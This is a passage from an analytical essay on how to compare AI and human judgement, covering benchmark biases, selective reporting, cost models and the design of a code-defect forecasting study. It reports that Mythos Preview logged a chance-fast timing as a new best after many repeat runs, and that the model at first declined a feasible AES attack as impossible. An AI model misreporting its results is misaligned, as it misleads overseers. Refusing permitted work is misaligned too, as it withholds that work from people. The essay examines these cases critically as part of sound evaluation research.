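Luck can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, the AI would do equally well on both groups, but Mythos Preview's score fell from 83% to 30%. Most of the questions the experts couldn't answer were also harder for the AI, or impossible.

The result also depends on the experts' background. The Decoder notes that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the 23. In a robotics experiment by Anthropic, neither Claude nor the volunteers could program a robot to fetch a beach ball autonomously, but a researcher with more robotics experience then did.

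Faulty questions also tend to end up in the unsolved group, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the expected answer is wrong. Anthropic discarded four unsolved questions as broken before publication and later removed another six. In total, it removed ten of the original 27 unsolved questions, compared with three of the 76 that an expert had solved.

These removals also complicate comparisons over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 49.4% on the 17 unsolved questions that remain, while Mythos Preview scored 29.6% on a set that also included the six removed questions. If no model could have solved those six, Mythos Preview would have scored about 40% on the other 17, so perhaps half of the apparent gain comes from removing them.

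The AI's successes on the unsolved questions were also less reliable. Of the human-solvable questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five of its five attempts. Of the unsolved questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% that often and another 44% only once or twice. The analysis, which Mythos Preview carried out and Anthropic published, describes such successes as often lucky. This matters to anyone who plans to rely on a single answer. But the experts also benefited from having five attempts, since a question counted as "human-solvable" if at least one of five people answered it correctly.

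### Tests that leave out what AI can do

Some benchmarks do the opposite and keep only questions that AI gets wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its creators tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. This is a sensible way to make a test that lasts, but it favours people in any comparison with the models used for the filtering. Those models must score close to zero at first, even if the rejected questions included many that they could answer and people could not.

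The bias fades as models change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which mostly tests knowledge and reasoning, even though the model refused 9% of the questions. A low score on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability unless the model is newer than those used to filter the questions.

Filtering out the questions that an AI model answers correctly also increases the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 draft questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that a model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, because the model's answers to them never match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and any model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

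Something like this seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes a review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers or showed them to be misleading. The exam's developers later did their own check and put the figure at 18%. The experts who reviewed the questions before release had spent only a few minutes on each.

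To detect this kind of filtering, readers can look for a description of how the questions were collected and check whether any were rejected because of a model's answers. If the developers kept the rejected questions, they can score people and models on a random sample of the whole pool. They can also have specialists recheck the questions that every model gets wrong, as long as they recheck an equal number of the others, since correcting only the errors that lower the models' scores would bias the comparison in the models' favour.

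Refusals can also affect the result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when an older model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The first score includes the older model's answers, and the second depends partly on Anthropic's safety policy. To compare judgement, it's better to score people and the AI only on the questions the AI answered, and to report separately how many it refused. Even then, those questions may be easier or harder than the ones it refused.

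### Tasks that are quick to score

Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can score in minutes, because they can run them many times at little cost. Developers prefer such tasks for training too, so these tests tend to favour AI by covering the kind of work it has been trained on most.

A model can score much higher on Anthropic's own tests than the company's overall opinion of it would suggest. In one test, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. A 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human effort, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. Anthropic reports that the model beat the top human thresholds on almost all the research tasks in this collection, yet "does not seem close" to being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. In a survey of 18 staff members, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level colleague. Staff reported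 weaknesses including taste, checking its own work and managing vague tasks that last a week.

The company no longer relies on these tasks to decide whether a model is close to automating AI research. Its staff's opinion isn't neutral either, because the model could replace them. But the tasks can miss large differences between models, whatever the staff think.

When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, the result depended on the task. The two models did about equally well on automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each of them 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, and both times it got stuck checking its own work. In one run it gave up on telling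 the two muscle-regulating proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other it produced no designs and was silent for the last eight hours.

Three runs are far too few to rank the models reliably, and no human team attempted the project. But the failure was due to poor judgement, because Opus 5 kept spending time on checks that no longer helped. A model has much less opportunity to make that mistake on a short task with an automatic score.

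Researchers can detect this bias by sorting tasks by how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, then checking whether the AI's advantage shrinks as the wait grows. They can also hide the score on an automatically scored task, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in part of TasteVal. Models look much weaker on work that no computer can score, such as the proposals Baig and colleagues used, though that difference could have other causes.

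### Well-documented fields and insider knowledge

A model is trained on far more text than any person could read, so it has an advantage when the answer depends on combining facts from many publications. On BioMysteryBench, for example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some questions by using what it had learned about biological mechanisms, where an expert would have had to combine several databases or analyse many earlier studies together.

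Whether this counts as better judgement depends on what the comparison is for. A laboratory that wants the right answer has no reason to care whether it came from wide reading. But the result may not hold in a new field with few publications.

Researchers can check whether a model is relying on what it has read by testing it on unpublished material. One of the tests in Mythos Preview's system card uses RNA sequences and measurements that have never been published. Participants had to work out from a small set of measurements how a sequence affects its function, predict the function of other sequences and design new ones. The human participants, drawn since 2018 from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, had two to three hours. Mythos Preview's average result over eight attempts was better than those of 90% of them on prediction and three quarters of them on design.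 It didn't beat the best person on either. The model can't have achieved this result only by recalling what it had read, although the general methods for such problems are well documented.

Tasks that depend on insider knowledge favour people instead. A researcher often knows what a team has already tried, which results its managers care about and which parts of a system matter in practice, and much of this is never written down. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview wrote a long tutorial whose central argument was irrelevant because the company's production models used a different method. Anyone on the team might have known that, but the model had read some of the relevant code and hadn't checked which method was in use, so the mistake was partly a failure of judgement.

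Missing context may also have held the models back in the next-step study. The models saw the work that came before the detour, but the researcher may have remembered a conversation with a colleague or a similar crash from the month before. This would bias the result against the models by an amount we can't determine, whereas the selection of detours would bias it in their favour.

Researchers can test whether context explains why insiders outperform an AI by adding equally skilled people from outside the organisation and giving them exactly what the AI gets. If the outsiders do as badly as the AI, the insiders' advantage probably comes from what they know about the project. Researchers can also ask the insiders to write down the relevant background beforehand, give it to the AI, and measure how much its decisions improve.

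### Announcing only the successes

People who use or sell AI can also select tasks after the fact by publicising the ones that went well. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

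One success like this shows that Claude can solve such a problem. To learn how often it does, readers need to know how many similar problems engineers gave it. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another Claude model. About a quarter of the sessions therefore didn't clearly succeed, and the essay describes none of them. The 76% also has a selection problem, because engineers decide which tasks to give Claude and may hold back the ones they expect it to fail. In a METR trial of AI tools, developers also withheld some of their tasks.

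Models can also report selectively. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, after it had finished speeding up a program, ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. That run was about two standard deviations faster than usual, and chance alone would produce three or four runs that fast in 160 repeats. A person who saw only the final record would credit the model with an improvement it hadn't made.

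Selective reporting favours the side that does the reporting. The usual sign is a list of successes, such as solved problems, with no count of the attempts. A developer can avoid this by publishing the list of tasks before the AI starts and then reporting the result of every attempt, including those it stopped early. To compare the AI with people, the developer would also need people to attempt the same tasks, since even a low AI success rate might be higher than theirs.

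## Separating judgement from speed, effort and cost

Even a full record of attempts doesn't show whether an AI succeeded because it chose well or because it could make many bad choices. A model can try a hundred ideas while a person thinks through one. If a reliable test then identifies the idea that works, the 99 failures do little harm, and the result looks the same as one reached through good judgement.

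### Many tries and a reliable check

Suppose an AI picks the right repair for a fault 60% of the time and an engineer picks it 85% of the time. The engineer tries once. The AI makes *n* independent tries, and a test shows which repairs work. The AI fails only if every try fails, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.4ⁿ.

With five tries this is 99%, well above the engineer's 85%, although the AI's judgement is worse on every single try.

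Without the test, the AI has five suggestions and no way to tell which is right. If it picks one at random, its success rate falls back to 60%. If there are only two possible repairs, choosing the one it suggested most often raises the rate to 68%.

A model's tries often aren't independent, though. Suppose the AI always repairs half of the faults and has a 20% chance per try of repairing each of the others, which averages to 60%. At least one of five tries then succeeds on 84% of faults, slightly less often than the engineer's single try. Extra tries don't help on a fault that needs an idea the model never produces.

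The test also has to be accurate. If it passes every working repair but also one in five of the faulty ones, the first repair to pass works 88% of the time, and more tries can't raise that rate. On a harder fault, where only 5% of the AI's tries are right, the first repair to pass works just 21% of the time. Real tests can be this inaccurate. In METR's study of pull requests, maintainers accepted only about 40% of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests.

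### Four ways to match conditions

Now suppose each of the AI's tries takes two hours and costs $100, while each of the engineer's takes four hours and costs $400. The test is reliable and free.

| What each side gets | AI's success rate | Engineer's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 60% | 85% |
| Four hours | 84% (two tries) | 85% (one try) |
| $400 | 97% (four tries) | 85% (one try) |

The engineer wins the first comparison, almost ties the second and loses the third, though nobody's judgement has changed.

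Giving both sides the same number of tries comes closest to measuring judgement, but one try is hard to define. An engineer rejects several ideas before trying one, and a model may do the same while it reasons. The amount of reasoning is adjustable, and on TASTE the best model's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort.

Giving humans and AI equal time is the natural choice when there is a deadline. But a developer can run many copies of a model at once, so an hour of AI work might involve one agent or a thousand. Giving both sides the same budget accounts for the copies, but the result then depends on wages and computing prices, so the winner can change from one year to the next. In TasteVal, for example, an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5.

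Comparing effort by hours can give a very different result from comparing it by cost, as in Anthropic's project on supervising strong models with weak ones. The agents far outperformed Anthropic's two researchers and, according to Anthropic, used roughly $18,000 of computing over 800 cumulative hours. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week at TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, they worked 80 hours in total for about $9,500. The agents therefore used ten times as many hours but only about twice as much money. A second week would have brought the researchers' cost roughly level with the agents', but nobody knows how much more progress they would have made.

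The fourth method is to test both sides at many budgets and plot quality against budget. In the repair example, the AI leads at every budget when budgets are measured in money. When they are measured in time and both sides keep trying, the lead switches repeatedly. The engineer takes a narrow lead every four hours, on finishing a try, and the AI regains it two hours later. Measuring full curves takes many hours of human work, because people have to be tested at the long budgets too, but a test at a single budget can't show that the curves cross.

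### RE-Bench and time horizons

In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR introduced in 2024, whether AI or human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours.

AI had a large lead on the short time budget and people had a large lead on the long one, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which budget they tested. Two hours may be barely enough for a person to understand an unfamiliar problem and get a first program running. After that, progress depends more on deciding what to try once the obvious ideas run out, and in 2024 people used the extra time much better than AI did.

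In TasteVal, the closest later comparison, people no longer have the advantage when given a long time to work. With up to 120 hours for each attempt, Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of the best experts. This result applies to problems with a clear score. On more open-ended projects, models can still waste a long time limit, as Claude Opus 5 did when it got stuck checking its own protein designs.

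Anthropic reports that time horizons, the length of task models can complete, have also been doubling faster, about every four months compared with every seven months earlier. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

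These figures don't compare models with people. The hours are how long a person would need for the task, and a model might finish a 12-hour task in minutes. The model also succeeds only half the time. If the tries are independent and the user can reliably check each answer, the chance of getting a correct one within five tries is 97%. Without a check, the user would have to act on answers that are wrong half the time.

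### Faster code and a robot dog

In Anthropic's code-optimisation test, the model repeatedly rewrites a program, runs it and times it. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup, while a researcher takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. This comparison doesn't hold time, money or the number of attempts equal. Anthropic reports how long the researcher takes but not how long the model took, and it doesn't estimate how large a speedup a person could achieve in a week.

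Comparing the two speedups directly also exaggerates the difference between Mythos Preview and the researcher, because successive speedups multiply. If every successful rewrite made the program 10% faster, a fourfold speedup would take about 15 rewrites and a 52-fold speedup about 41. Mythos Preview would then have made nearly three times as many improvements as the researcher, although its speedup was 13 times as large.

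The model could have found those 41 by choosing well, or by trying several hundred rewrites and keeping the ones that ran faster. Both would produce the same score, because timing a program and checking its output take very little time or effort. The model must have some sense of which rewrites are promising, since most random changes break a program. But the test is much stronger evidence of fast search and execution than of judgement. The number of rewrites tried, and the share that helped, would be better evidence of judgement than the final speed.

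Sometimes an AI is fast because it makes good choices. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic staff without robotics expertise programmed a robot dog. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without AI took 361 minutes, the team with an older Claude model took 181, and Opus 4.7 on its own took less than ten.

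Faster typing alone could not have produced Opus 4.7's result in connecting to the robot's sensors. The staff had struggled to choose between several ways of connecting to them. Opus 4.7 quickly identified the best one, and much of its code worked first time. It wrote about 1,000 lines, compared with more than 10,000 by the AI-assisted team.

Opus 4.7 also made a poor choice when it used an outdated algorithm to detect the ball. Ilie and colleagues think this is probably why one of its three attempts at that task took much longer than the others. The model lost some minutes but worked around the problem and still got the result. The comparison was with beginners, so it doesn't show how Opus 4.7's choices compare with a roboticist's.

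### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the most reliable check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, organised into 372 groups of results. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model obtained a result on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 groups are full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.

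A 6% success rate hardly matters for the mathematics, because a failed attempt does no harm once somebody recognises it as a failure, but an engineer with that record would soon be out of work. Lean fully checked 42% of the results. The rest relied on slower checking, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

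The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. If each failed problem used as much computing as each successful one, the total per result was nearly 11 times as high, at about 32 hours and $1,000 to $11,000. That is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had left open.

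The low cost is evidence of judgement. When answers can be checked reliably, someone who is right with probability *p* on each try needs 1/*p* tries on average, so poor judgement raises the cost. There are far too many possible arguments for blind search to find a proof in three hours, so the model must often have picked promising approaches early. How often is unclear, because OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Some successes were far more expensive. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

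An announcement of successes is much weaker evidence of judgement when it omits the number of failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results and put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each result and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* proposes a fixed collection of open problems as a remedy, so that everyone can see how many a model leaves unsolved.

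In the most famous case, a person supplied much of the direction. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

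*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. In his account, he began with an easier version of the setting and directed the work towards one that might let him combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 17 million lines of Lean prove the theorem, but they can't show whose judgement mattered more.

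*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI will overtake people wherever a good check exists, even if its judgement on a single try is no better. Lean cannot test whether a theorem deserves the effort, and in October the model worked on problems that OpenAI had given it.

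### The attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

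The researcher wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management, so the model made the mathematical choices, not all of which were good. Two agents investigated the key idea, and the first wrongly rejected it as infeasible. A single agent with that judgement would have missed the attack, but the second agent found a way to make the idea work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that the attack was sound.

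*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a cryptographer's commentary from July 2026, stresses that the agents' result is easy to check because the attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK. It also observes that the attack needed only a more thorough use of well-known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics.

This makes HAWK look mainly like a success for thorough search, but the reviewers had the same tools for two years. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, without establishing whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The second agent showed good judgement in seeing that this was worth pursuing when the first did not. We don't know how many hours the human experts spent on the same question. If they spent very few, the model's advantage may have been effort.

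Anthropic's other attack, on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, shows a clearer failure of judgement. Mythos Preview at first wouldn't attempt the task because it judged an improvement impossible, and later it favoured switching to a different cipher. The researcher's messages contained no cryptographic ideas, only reminders to keep the target and look for something worth publishing. Within about a week, the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

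The model could do the work but had misjudged whether it was worth attempting, and a person who wasn't a cryptographer had judged that better. (He or she may just have been stubborn. One success can't separate the two.)

The AES attack is also far too slow for anyone to run. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. When checking is this slow, a model that produces ten plausible but wrong attacks along with one real one creates months of work, and its ability to judge which attack is real becomes valuable again.

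### Why output is not judgement

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

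Neither number measures the quality of decisions. An engineer who has an AI write the code can merge eight times as much of it without making better decisions about what to build. Those decisions may get worse, because the engineer has less time to think about each change.

Producing more work with AI doesn't add value in proportion. Respondents to a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026) reported that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

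Part of the gap between speed and value comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it didn't save four years of pay.

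Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. AI models estimated how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

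### METR's productivity trials

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In METR's trials, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for and compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet in 2026, METR's survey respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust the self-reported multiples.

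METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more). The reduction was 4% for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the sample. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more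 developers to refuse.

Developers could also no longer easily say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR believes that the true speedup in early 2026 was larger than its estimates, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

The trials would be weak evidence about judgement even if everyone had complied. Developers can lose time waiting for a model with excellent judgement and checking its work, and they can save time with a model that has poor judgement if they ignore its advice and use it only to type out code. The trials also compared hours, although some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

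### When speed and cost should count

Someone deciding what to use doesn't need to separate judgement from speed, effort and cost, as long as the price they consider includes failures and checking. A company gets the same benefit from a faster program whether insight or trial and error produced it, and speed and price are part of what makes one option better than another.

If each try costs *a*, each check costs *c* and a try is right with probability *p*, the average cost of a correct result is

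(*a* + *c*)/*p*.

For the AI and the engineer in the repair example, who are right 60% and 85% of the time, this gives:

| Cost of each check | AI, at $100 a try | Engineer, at $400 a try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $167 | $471 |
| $620 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $2,000 | $3,500 | $2,824 |

The AI is cheaper overall when a check costs less than $620. Above that, the engineer is cheaper, because their better judgement saves more on checking than their pay adds. A program that a computer can time in seconds belongs in the first row. The AES attack took a month of human checking, so it is much closer to the last row.

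The formula also assumes that a failed try can be repeated. A laboratory that commits three years to one line of research gets only one try, and so does an engineer whose repair has to work the first time. For such a decision, choosing the AI in this example saves $300 but raises the chance of being wrong from 15% to 40%.

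## Designing a comparison that could settle the question

Proposed code changes are a good test of technical judgement because projects produce them in large numbers and many faults become apparent within months. A study could ask an AI and a group of maintainers to estimate separately the probability that each proposed change will cause a defect within six months. The researchers would then check whose estimates were more accurate.

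### Collecting the forecasts

Most changes are harmless, so a judge who always predicted "no defect" would usually be right. The researchers can make the test more informative by sampling at random from the riskiest tenth of changes, as ranked by a statistical model that is not one of the judges being compared. A simple model is enough. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study from Prime Video, describes earlier research in which the size and complexity of a change were the strongest predictors of defects.

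*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in such a ranking at Meta, the riskiest 10% of changes included 27.9% of those that caused serious faults. If 15% of all changes cause some kind of defect and the ranking predicts those defects equally well, about 42% of the sampled changes will cause one. The comparison's result will then apply only to risky changes, but those most need good judgement.

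For each change, the human judge is a maintainer of the same project who didn't write the change and has no say in whether it is accepted. The maintainer and the AI get the same frozen copy of the project, with its history, the description of the change and the test results up to the day the copy was frozen. The maintainers write down beforehand any background a reviewer would need, and the AI gets those notes. The researchers remove the author's name and any label that shows whether a person or an AI wrote the code, though its style may reveal this.

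Both sides forecast before anyone decides whether to accept the change, so the outcome can't be in the model's training data. The results take long enough to arrive that developers will probably have released a better model by then.

The people who decide on the change must not see the forecasts. If they read a correct warning and repaired the fault, the warning would be scored as wrong. But if either judge reports a security hole, it would be unethical for the researchers to withhold the warning for six months. They should pass it on and count the change as defective if the project confirms the hole.

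The researchers grade the probabilities with the Brier score, which penalises confident errors most. Someone who gave every change a 42% chance would score about 0.24, so a judge has to score below that to show any skill at telling risky changes from safe ones.

Language models don't always pass even a modest test of this kind, as a study at Meta shows. When Abreu and colleagues held back the riskiest 10% of changes, a language model without training on risk caught 19% fewer serious faults than the simple statistical model. After training on past changes that had or hadn't caused such faults, it caught 52% more than the statistical model. The study used 2024 models and didn't compare them with engineers' forecasts.

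A judge can also predict a defect for the wrong reason, so the study should ask each side to mark the lines where it expects the defect. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) compared similar output from Meta's risk model with the lines that experts had blamed for outages. The two passages the model highlighted in each change covered those lines 54% of the time and made up about a quarter of the changed code.

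### Tracing a defect to the change that caused it

When a program fails, it is often unclear which change was responsible. The standard automatic method attributes the failure to whichever change last touched the lines that the repair altered, but that change may only have renamed a variable. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only about half of the changes identified by this method had introduced a bug.

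A revert, which undoes an earlier change, is clearer evidence. But reverts made up only about 13% of the repairs in the 22 projects that Nam and colleagues studied, so a study that relied on reverts alone would miss most defects. After filtering the reverts by their stated reasons, Nam and colleagues kept about half of the changes they had first marked as defective.

The researchers should therefore pay two engineers who haven't seen the forecasts to find the cause of each repair and each revert. They should also count faults that reviewers find before accepting a change, if the programmer confirms them. Otherwise the study would leave out the faults that people are best at catching.

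Mistakes in this tracing make the better judge harder to identify. If 10% of the recorded outcomes are wrong at random, a true lead of five percentage points in accuracy shrinks to four, and the study needs about 56% more cases to detect it.

### Changes that nobody accepted

Some outcomes will be missing, because when a project refuses a change, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a defect. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem* because earlier decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see.

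It can reverse the result. In the invented example below, a refusal counts as a human forecast that there is a defect, and an acceptance counts as a forecast that there is none.

| Proposed changes | Maintainers right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 accepted | 650 (81%) | 680 (85%) |
| 200 refused | 150 (75%) | 110 (55%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 790 (79%) |

The maintainers were slightly better overall, because they rightly refused many changes that the AI would have let through. But the researchers would see only the first row and conclude that the AI was better. In the proposed study, one maintainer makes the forecast and a different maintainer decides, but colleagues are likely to worry about the same changes, so the bias would remain.

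In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants await trial in jail. They could see whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Part of their solution relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing more people than others.

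The same method would work for code if a project assigned its changes to reviewers at random. Suppose a lenient maintainer accepts 900 of 1,000 changes and a strict one accepts 800 of another 1,000. The AI then picks the 100 it considers riskiest from the lenient maintainer's 900, and the researchers treat those as refused. They know the outcome of all 900, so they can compare the number of defects in the remaining 800 with the number in the strict maintainer's 800. If the AI's 800 contain fewer, it chose its extra refusals better than the strict maintainer did.

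Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that decisions based on their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But reviewers in open-source projects usually choose what to review, so researchers using this method there would have to persuade projects to give up that choice. The method also compares a lenient maintainer helped by the AI with a strict maintainer alone, so it doesn't test what would happen if the AI accepted a change that the lenient maintainer had refused.

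Another complication with bail decisions is that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. Similarly, a maintainer may reject harmless code because it is ugly. Asking maintainers for the probability that the code will cause harm avoids guessing their forecast from their decision.

The most convincing remedy is to accept a random sample of the refused changes. A project could release 20 of the 200 to a small group of users and count each result as ten. But this means knowingly releasing code that a maintainer thinks is faulty, which no responsible project would do with a suspected security hole. Running the changes on an isolated copy of the software would be safer, but some faults appear only in real use.

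Statistical adjustment takes much less work. It estimates the missing outcomes from accepted changes that resemble the refused ones. This fails if the maintainers refuse every change of a certain kind, because there are no accepted ones to learn from. It also fails if they noticed something that the records don't show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under assumptions that rule out both problems. When the decision-maker had extra information, it gives a range of possible answers instead.

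That range can be wide. In the example, the AI predicted no defect for 120 of the 200 refused changes. Overall, the AI would be nine percentage points less accurate than the maintainers if all 120 would have been harmful, and 15 points more accurate if all would have been harmless.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with expert opinion where experts consistently agree. This takes little extra work, but it would assume that the experts are right, which is what the study is supposed to test.

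For an open-source study, the most practical choice is probably to have engineers investigate only the refused changes on which the AI and the maintainers disagree, since the others can't affect which side is ahead. At two hours each, the 120 cases would take 240 hours and cost about $29,000 at TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour. Engineers won't settle all of them, so the study should also report the range of results that the unsettled cases allow.

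### How many cases the study needs

The Brier score's sample size depends on how much the two sides' scores differ from case to case, which a small pilot study can estimate. The calculation is simpler for accuracy, where a forecast counts as right if it puts the actual outcome above 50%. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and the maintainers 70%. The researchers want 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases is then about

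*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²,

where *d* is the difference of 0.05, and *V* measures how much chance affects the comparison on a single case. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

If the AI and the maintainers judge different cases, *V* is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30, or about 0.40. The study then needs about 1,250 cases per side, or 2,500 in all.

If the AI and the maintainers judge the same cases, the researchers can compare them case by case. *V* is then the share of cases on which only one side is right, minus *d*². If the AI alone is right on 15% of cases and the maintainers alone on 10%, *V* falls to about 0.25, and 780 cases judged by both sides are enough. Pairing reduces *V* this much because hard cases lower both scores and easy ones raise both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra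 data.

These numbers assume that each case gives independent evidence, but changes from the same project share a programming style, a set of tests and often an author. An AI that understands one project well will tend to do well on all its changes. Taking *m* cases from each project multiplies the number needed by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the correlation, within a project, of the AI's lead over the maintainer. With a correlation of 0.1, the requirements are as follows.

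| Cases per project | Projects | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 10 | 148 | about 1,480 |
| 50 | 92 | about 4,600 |

Ten cases per project is a reasonable compromise, because recruiting a project takes much more effort than adding a case. If a maintainer spends half an hour on each of 1,480 changes, the forecasts cost about $88,000.

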